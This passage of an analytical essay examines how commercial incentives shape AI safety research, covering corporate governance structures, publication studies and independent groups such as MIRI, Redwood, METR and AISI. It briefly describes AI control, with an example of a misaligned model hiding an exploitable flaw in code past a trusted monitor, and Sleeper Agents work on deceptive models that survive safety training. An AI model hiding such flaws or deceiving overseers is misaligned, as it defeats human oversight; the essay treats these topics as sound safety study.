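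It is also unclear who would make the trustees do their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but this one serves a purpose instead. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can take the trustees to court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm profits, but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable. Under the 2023 design, large majorities of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't see how large those majorities must be.

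No public dispute has yet tested the Trust. Its directors could ask for regular figures on alignment staff and computing power, or refuse to back a chief executive who kept cutting either. That would affect research more than any single veto, but the Trust's published powers don't require it.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of publicly traded companies to drop their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers each of a company's many shareholders an extra $1,000 and plans to recover the money by cutting safety. Each shareholder would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were theirs alone. But if each shareholder's choice has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth just $5 to them, so nearly everyone sells. Managers who foresee this may cut safety themselves to keep the bidder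 away.

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI start-ups pay scarce researchers in shares, and their suppliers of computing power often own large stakes. These "superstakeholders" gain from growth as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, investors were negotiating to buy employees' shares. A sale completed a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

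On this argument, even a nonprofit board or trust that can overrule ordinary shareholders can still lose to its own workforce. Anthropic's employee vote is a small example, because it gives people whose wealth depends on the company a say over one of the Trust's directors.

The best reply is that researchers who care about safety can threaten to leave too, and Anthropic exists because a group of them left OpenAI. The chapter's account of 2023 is also explicitly speculative. Employees may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman, or because his dismissal surprised them and looked like a mistake, rather than for money. The safety committee's later delays also suggest that drift is not inevitable.

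The reply depends on employees staying safety-minded and hard to replace. Sam Marks expects staff to lose influence as AI does more of the research. If that happens, the owners of data centres would keep their influence, and the balance of influence could shift towards the superstakeholders with the least interest in alignment.

One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. According to the chapter, though, safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually pay out after about three years, whereas some dangers may take much longer to appear. The benchmark studies also suggest that if a company tied pay to safety measures that track general capability, it would be rewarding its safety staff for capability research.

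The chapter also considers special kinds of debt. A company might not have to repay a bond if it met its social goals, or a cheap loan might turn into shares if it abandoned them, diluting everyone else's stake. Either would make abandoning those goals expensive for the people who usually profit from it. But few investors would accept such terms when lending the tens of billions that a frontier laboratory needs.

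### Why formal control can fail

Weiss gives an example in which commercial pressure works even on a director who cares only about the public. Suppose a product would be worth 5 units to society as it stands, and 15 with an extra safety feature. The investor the company depends on threatens to withdraw unless it launches immediately. If the company closes, society gets nothing. The director will therefore launch without the feature, because 5 is better than 0, and society loses 10 units because of the investor's pressure. The director would let the company close only if the unfinished product did more harm than good.

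A director might agree to move an alignment team onto the next product if the company would otherwise lose its supply of chips. Nobody would have acted in bad faith, and the director would still have formal control.

Weiss also doubts that independent directors would always make better decisions. They have less reason than founders to hide a risk, but they usually understand the technology less well. They might miss a real danger, or block a safe product because they distrust the founders who vouch for it. Their disadvantage is smallest when the difficult questions are about effects on society, and greatest when they are about whether a system will stay under control, the main concern of alignment research.

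Profit caps have a different weakness, which is that they limit only what an investor earns from its shares. Microsoft could still profit by selling computing power to OpenAI and building products on its models. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals such as early access to technology.

A cap on returns can even give an investor a financial reason to oppose a safety feature. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and an investor who owns half of it can receive at most $50 million. A proposed safety feature has an equal chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million. Without the cap, the investor's half would be worth $60 million or $45 million, an average gain of $2.5 million. With the cap, the investor would get $50 million or $45 million, an average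 loss of $2.5 million.

Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile but have some use. They work best when a company doesn't depend heavily on any one backer and its independent directors are unusually competent. However, investors and talented staff may prefer companies with ordinary shares and boards, and Weiss thinks society would then lose useful technology along with the dangerous kind.

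That is a strong case against requiring every AI start-up to adopt such a structure, the policy Weiss is mainly considering, but a weaker one against using it at a frontier laboratory. Weiss accepts that famous companies can impose unusual terms on investors, and only a few companies can train the most capable models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would also count some of the lost investment as a benefit. Independent directors could narrow the gap in knowledge by hiring technical staff who answer to them, which OpenAI's safety committee does not appear to have done.

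### Rules for research itself

These structures mostly govern directors, so rules about research would be more direct. OpenAI came closest to such a rule with its disputed promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had already secured, but it named no one to measure the share and published no record of the team's use.

Under a better version, the company would set aside a fixed part of its computing power each quarter and publish how much safety teams requested, received and used. Suppose a company reserves 100,000 chip-hours and its safety teams use only 40,000. If they requested 100,000 and managers granted 40,000, the company has broken its promise. If they requested only 40,000, they may need more staff rather than more chips. An outside body would have to check the figures. OpenAI's safety committee could do this if it had staff, and the agreements with the attorneys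 general already require the company to give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs.

Even if a company honestly kept a reserve for safety research, managers could spend all of it on safety work that also improves the product. Marks's proposal to require laboratories to devote substantial computing power to open research would help, because a company gains less from steering a project towards its own products if rivals can read the results. The requirement would also give safety researchers an answer to colleagues who want to keep useful findings secret.

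The drawback is that publication also gives every competitor any capability gains from the research. Companies would need exemptions for dangerous findings, and they would be tempted to claim them for valuable ones. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two kinds of finding apart. Someone outside the company would have to approve each exemption.

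No government appears to have tried a requirement of this kind. The closest existing requirement is that OpenAI publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain recommends that the report cover how often the safety committee has intervened, as well as the committee's staff and budget. The report could also include figures on computing power for alignment, but the published terms don't seem to require them.

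Making commitments legally enforceable can also lead companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of safety rules to comply with Californian and European requirements, and it can be penalised under California law for breaking them. Not For Private Gain found these rules weaker than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. For example, the voluntary rules cover models that OpenAI uses internally, while the enforceable ones mostly cover models it releases. If a law let each laboratory choose its own reserve for safety research, laboratories might make similarly modest commitments, so legislators would probably have to set a minimum.

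Richard Ngo has proposed that people state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, which they could do without a law requiring it. This would not stop a company from redirecting research, but it would make it harder for researchers to adjust their reasons to fit each new project. Anthropic's researchers partly did this in 2021, but they did not name any result that would make the company stop.

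Companies can fail to act in time on their own safety thresholds, even when they put them in writing. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it would update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. By September 2026 it had classified Astra's hacking ability as critical without having made the update. The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and promised new safeguards, but the company was working out its response after the threshold had been reached.

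Christiano's statement is the most useful recent attempt by an individual. He gave dated estimates of the risk and explained his reasons. He expects automated research to speed up AI sharply, and he thinks current training may teach systems to seek power. Others can later check whether he changed his mind and why. But he did not say what OpenAI would have to do, or refuse to do, for him to resign.

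## What independent, academic and government groups do differently

Boards and trusts rarely decide which research a company does, so organisations with nothing to sell offer a better test of whether commercial needs influence that choice. If commercial needs do, nonprofits, universities and government institutes should choose different projects from companies, and their work should add less to capability.

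### What companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in one category. They also judged how far each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. The table gives the number of papers in each category and summarises these judgements.

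| Research area | Share of papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including RLHF and methods that extend it | 39% | Yes, greatly |
| Interpretability | 24% | Indirectly |
| Robustness: behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Yes, in high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Perhaps, through what developers learn |
| Power-seeking | 4% | No, and it might limit them |
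| Honesty | 4% | Yes |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods of building AI | 3% | Not soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 3% | Very little |
| Model organisms: small models that researchers make misaligned in order to study them | 1% | Very little |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0% | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0% | Only by making more uses possible |

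The largest category has the clearest commercial benefit, as the claim predicts. Within it, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods close to RLHF over debate, because debate would take years to produce benefits. But the overall distribution of papers matches the claim only loosely. Only 4% of the papers are about honesty, although more honest models would be much more useful. Interpretability makes up 24%, even though its benefits to products are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's history and values more than its commercial incentives.

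Delaney and colleagues' sample contains only companies, so it can't show whether a university would also have devoted 39% of its effort to human feedback. It also leaves out research the companies didn't publish. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects on human feedback and 100 on interpretability. It publishes 60 of the interpretability projects but only 20 of the human-feedback projects, because the rest would help competitors. Interpretability then makes up 75% of its papers but half of its work. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may hold back research that makes their systems more useful, so the real share of human feedback could well be higher than 39%. Companies also have a good safety reason to hold back some robustness research, because it could help attackers.

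Some published work is also missing, because the search rules excluded DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. The zero for safety among several AI systems therefore understates DeepMind's work in that area.

### Companies and universities side by side

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) directly compares corporate and academic research. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety or reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

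Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This counts somewhat against the view that having a product simply crowds out safety research, although companies may label more of their ordinary work as safety research.

Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about what happens after companies release their models. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and with problems such as misinformation and persuasion. These papers made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The search was crude, because a paper on predicting share prices would count under finance. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety or reliability.

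The difference between companies and universities is clearer within the categories. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, but on accuracy, which covers made-up facts and coding errors, they published 28 and companies published 24. Accuracy therefore took up about twice as large a share of the companies' work. The remaining risks made up about 3% of company papers and 5% of university papers. Customers complain about made-up facts, so commercial pressure would produce roughly this pattern. But the numbers are small and depend on which words the researchers searched for.

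These gaps are also weak evidence about alignment. Strauss and colleagues think companies neglect harms to users partly for commercial reasons and partly because many of their researchers worry more about existential risk. An alignment researcher might agree with that priority. The study doesn't measure capability side effects either, so it can't show whether university safety papers did less to speed up AI.

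Universities also have less choice of subject than the comparison implies. Companies can study their users' conversations and their products' failures, while outside researchers mostly rely on press reports of incidents and a few public collections of chats. More academics might study released products if they could get the data.

Companies also influence academic work in other ways. Their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities, even though the data left out the InstructGPT paper, which has roughly 13,000. If academics take up subjects that companies have made important, company and university research will look similar for a reason unrelated to the technology. Companies published less in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington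 also published less, so secrecy can't fully explain the decline.

### Six groups without a chatbot

Neither study covers the nonprofits and government bodies that do much of the independent work on alignment. The table compares six of them.

| Group | Who pays | Main work | Handling of capability side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Private donors and foundations | Theory of intelligent agents, later policy and outreach | Decided in 2018 to keep most results private |
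| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Donors and foundations | Theory, such as how to find out what a model knows but doesn't report | Works on questions far from current products |
| Redwood Research | Mainly foundation grants | Control of models that may be misaligned | Publishes its methods |
| METR | Mainly donations | Tests of what AI agents can do without help | Keeps many of its test tasks private |
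| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), Prague | Foundation grants | How groups of agents behave, and the psychology of language models | Left some ideas unpublished |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Taxpayers | Tests of new models, safety research, grants and advice | Gives some findings only to governments and developers |

MIRI went furthest in trying to keep its safety research from advancing capabilities. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Import AI (2018) reported that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought some of its new research might produce insights useful for capability. He also thought researchers would work faster if they didn't have to explain themselves to a wide audience. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI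 research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how open such research should be. MIRI's funders had included the investor Peter Thiel and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with money from Elon Musk.

Companies also keep research secret, but they usually still use it, for example by putting a better training method into their next model. MIRI had no model to put its ideas into, so secrecy could limit their effect. But secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether the research was any good. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had too little hope in the research to keep it as their main effort, and in 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and outreach.

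However, a nonprofit can have capability ambitions even without a revenue target. Ngo's understanding in *What just happened?* is that MIRI once justified trying to build general AI itself, using its own theory, by arguing that nobody could align the kind others were likely to build.

The Prague group made a smaller sacrifice when it left its 2023 ideas about language models unpublished, including some for programs built around the models to make them better agents. It continued working on the theory of agents made up of other agents instead. Withholding the ideas probably delayed the field very little, because researchers at Princeton and Google had already published ReAct, their method for tool-using models. But the group still passed up work that would have brought it attention.

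Jan Kulveit, who leads the group, has said that Open Philanthropy funds it. A commenter on *What just happened?* put the group's total funding at about $2 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Kulveit attributes the group's shortage of money and staff before 2026 to its restraint, but the shortage may have had other causes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose owners had been major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022 and left many groups short of money.

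### Control, from nonprofit to company

Redwood's work on control is the best example of outsiders choosing a problem that companies had left alone. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the companies in their sample, and the only paper they knew of that used the term in this sense came from Redwood.

Suppose a capable model that may be misaligned writes 1,000 programs and hides a flaw in one of them that it could exploit later. People have time to check only 20. If they pick at random, they have a 2% chance of finding the flawed program. If a weaker model that they have good reason to trust ranks all 1,000 by how suspicious they look, and puts the flawed program in the top 20 four times out of five, their chance rises to 80%, even though the capable model is no better behaved.

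Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and this is what happened. When AISI began its own research on control, no developer had control defences in place, so AISI's researchers had to invent some and then attack them. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed control monitors, according to *Reflections on AISI*, an essay by Geoffrey Irving.

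This supports the idea that groups without products choose differently. But it also shows that their work can become commercially valuable later, whatever the founders intended, because good monitors make AI agents easier to sell.

ARC, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, does research that is further from anything a company could sell. One problem it studies is how to extract a model's knowledge when the model gives a false answer because people want to hear it, despite having learned that it is false. Delaney and colleagues judged this research too theoretical to attract most companies. Ngo is somewhat worried that Christiano's current research on explaining how models work could still follow the path of RLHF, though he hasn't studied it closely enough to be confident.

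### Irving's move to government

Irving worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI as a whole. He thought most people at the laboratories meant well but were under constant market pressure to put speed before caution. He also thought governments could help companies to slow down together, and that few senior researchers were doing the technical work this needed. He had been uneasy about laboratory safety research that also sped up AI, and was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that even laboratories that want to put safety ahead of economic pressures "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

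His work changed when he changed employers. At first, much of it concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Later he spent most of his time advising research teams across the institute. None of this required him to build a stronger language model. But his interests had begun to change before he moved. He took the job because he wanted to work on coordination.

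His later change of mind is harder to explain that way. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was largely giving up technical safety research, because most of what he wanted to do needed a company's models and computing power. *Reflections on AISI* calls this "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or studying the internals of the most capable models. He thinks people who work there can easily start to see this as the research that matters most. He blames the narrow range of company safety work on this, on cultural preferences and on "a dose of groupthink".

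Irving's account supports the view that people's beliefs follow their jobs. It should also make readers a little wary of his present beliefs, because he was about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote that independent research matters. Ngo gives Irving and Christiano only some credit for leaving companies to work in government, because they were exchanging one kind of power for another.

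Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving the institute for family reasons. His new nonprofit, Resolution, launched under the name Sequent. Its founders considered joining a laboratory, where they would have had better access to models. They stayed outside partly because they might find that alignment is very hard and "need to yell" about it. They also think most safety research at the laboratories has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. In their view, people who join to try something else tend to get drawn into urgent work on current models. They admit the same could happen at Resolution.

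In an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2026, Irving said the laboratories used to be dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still lack large theory teams for "various cultural and historical reasons". If he is right, a laboratory could neglect theory even with all the money it needed. A nonprofit that hired its staff from laboratories might then neglect theory too.

Companies have sometimes done such work, including on one of the problems Resolution wants to solve. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater suspected that something was wrong but couldn't say where, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy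 to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution. OpenAI paid for this research before it had ChatGPT to sell, although the result counted against debate, one of the company's own proposals for overseeing advanced AI, and had no obvious use in a product.

### Side effects without a product

Universities can make AI more useful without meaning to help any particular company. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which made training on human preferences simpler and cheaper. RLHF trains a reward model and then looks for the language model that maximises *r* − β log(*p*/*p*₀), but for the best such model, the gap in reward between two answers to the same prompt equals the gap in β log(*p*/*p*₀). The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and DPO trains it directly on people's choices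 with the loss

−log σ(β log(*p*(A)/*p*₀(A)) − β log(*p*(B)/*p*₀(B))),

where A is the answer that people preferred and B is the one they rejected.

DPO removed the need to train a second network, or to have the model keep writing new answers during training. Meta used it to train its Llama 3 models. DPO is the clearest case against the idea that only companies turn alignment methods into commercial ones, and it fits the explanation that the overlap between safety and capability research lies in the technique. Open publication by a university can even make the side effect larger, because every developer can read the paper. But companies had already shown the value of RLHF with InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the Stanford group was improving on that method. Without those models, fewer academics would have been looking for a cheaper version.

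Nonprofits can also help developers by creating benchmarks for them to aim at. METR tests whether AI agents can carry out long tasks without help, to show when the agents might become dangerous. Delaney and colleagues point out that its early tests of whether agents could survive and copy themselves might help people build better agents, because machine learning advances more easily with a clear benchmark. METR now estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. It started measuring this as a warning, but developers quote the estimates as a sign of progress.

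The link is more direct for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, its funding gave it a better way to measure the ability it was trying to improve.

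A nonprofit's good intentions don't determine who gets the most use out of its tests. That doesn't make evaluation a mistake, because nobody can warn about dangerous abilities without measuring them.

Resolution may face a larger version of the same problem. It plans to automate much of its research, and wants to collect data from experts as they repeatedly exercise their judgement, so that AI models "climb up to higher levels of taste themselves". Such data would be extremely valuable to the frontier laboratories, where poor judgement about what to work on is one of the main things still holding back AI researchers. Resolution intends to publish quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also help capability, whereas MIRI's default was not to publish. Redwood also seems to be doing more work on making AI better at conceptual tasks, according to a commenter on *What just happened?*,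 who worried that people who copied this work might do more harm than those who had copied its research on control.

### Who pays and who grants access

Groups without customers still need their funders' approval. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A foundation that large can narrow the field to the research it prefers, much as a product can. But a foundation doesn't need its grantees to improve a chatbot, so this narrowing needn't push research towards capability.

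AISI set up the Alignment Project, the fund in that headline, to try to widen the choice. The fund has since grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of the money comes from OpenAI, a frontier laboratory, which announced a $7.5 million grant, about 22% of the total, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

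OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the fund chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). It also said outside teams could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", which comes close to admitting that what a company plans to build affects which safety research it does. OpenAI deserves some credit for funding research it might not have chosen, but the arrangement is still awkward because AISI also tests OpenAI's models.

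Donations from laboratory employees could soon create a bigger conflict of interest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's share sale has made it easier for them and their staff to donate. Many of them care about AI safety and will probably give to groups that work on it, including some that assess Anthropic.

Suppose an evaluation group gets $4 million of its $10 million budget from people who own Anthropic shares. Its director is deciding whether to call for a legal limit that would cut the value of those shares. Although no donor has threatened to leave, the director knows that losing the $4 million would mean laying off much of the staff. The donors might keep giving, and some might even welcome the criticism, but the group is less able to risk losing them. Researchers could check for this effect over the next few years by seeing whether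 groups that call for binding limits on companies grow more slowly than groups whose work companies can adopt voluntarily.

Outside groups also depend on developers for access to models. Resolution expects developers to keep some of their best models private for long periods. It thinks they may refuse to share these with groups that lack strong security, or may need a government's permission to share them at all. This is one reason it wants to be large. Strauss and colleagues add that academic partnerships with companies often give the company a say over publication. Delaney and colleagues compare the position of evaluation groups to that of auditors. If companies prefer evaluators whose tests are easy to pass, rigorous evaluators may get less work and less access. AISI has more influence than a small nonprofit because it speaks for a government and is larger. Cooperative AI Foundation's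 *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes AISI's growth from dozens of staff to hundreds.

The laboratories also hire people trained at other organisations. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI, a nonprofit, before he joined Anthropic, where he led *Sleeper Agents* (2024). His team trained models to behave deceptively and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little reason to fund such research on model organisms, since it could alarm the public and invite regulation, but Hubinger brought this kind of work to Anthropic and the company let him pursue it.

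Moving alignment researchers out of companies may be more useful at the moment than moving them in. Irving thinks that each extra alignment researcher at a company now achieves less and less, and that more of them should move to governments or nonprofits, according to a summary of his interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. However, moving researchers doesn't increase their number. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own hiring could make it harder for other new groups to get started.

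### Motive and means

The groups in the table do more work without an obvious customer than the companies do, and two of them gave up publishing ideas that they thought might speed up AI. This caution may come from who joins such groups rather than from having no product, since people who worry about speeding up AI are more likely to join them. Hubinger's case suggests that researchers keep some of their interests when they move, while Irving's suggests that a new employer can change those interests.

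The groups also lacked the means to do much harm. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, while Kulveit has described his group as small enough that anyone could join in anything they were interested in. A group that can't afford to train a frontier model can't advance the frontier that way, whatever its members want. OpenAI, by contrast, had unusually rich backers and a great deal of computing power, and it did capability research while it was still purely a nonprofit and didn't need to sell anything. It published the first paper on RLHF in 2017 and announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it created its for-profit arm.

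The comparison therefore supports a limited version of the claim. Commercial needs plausibly help explain why companies worked so much on human feedback and left research on control to others. They don't explain DPO, FrontierMath or GPT-2. Nobody has measured whether a pound spent at a nonprofit speeds up AI less than a pound spent on safety at a laboratory.

The Alignment Project could provide better evidence. Applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one should have had similar interests and abilities when they applied. If AISI followed both groups for five years, it could see how many of the unsuccessful applicants went to work for companies, and whether their research then moved closer to products than the funded researchers' work did.
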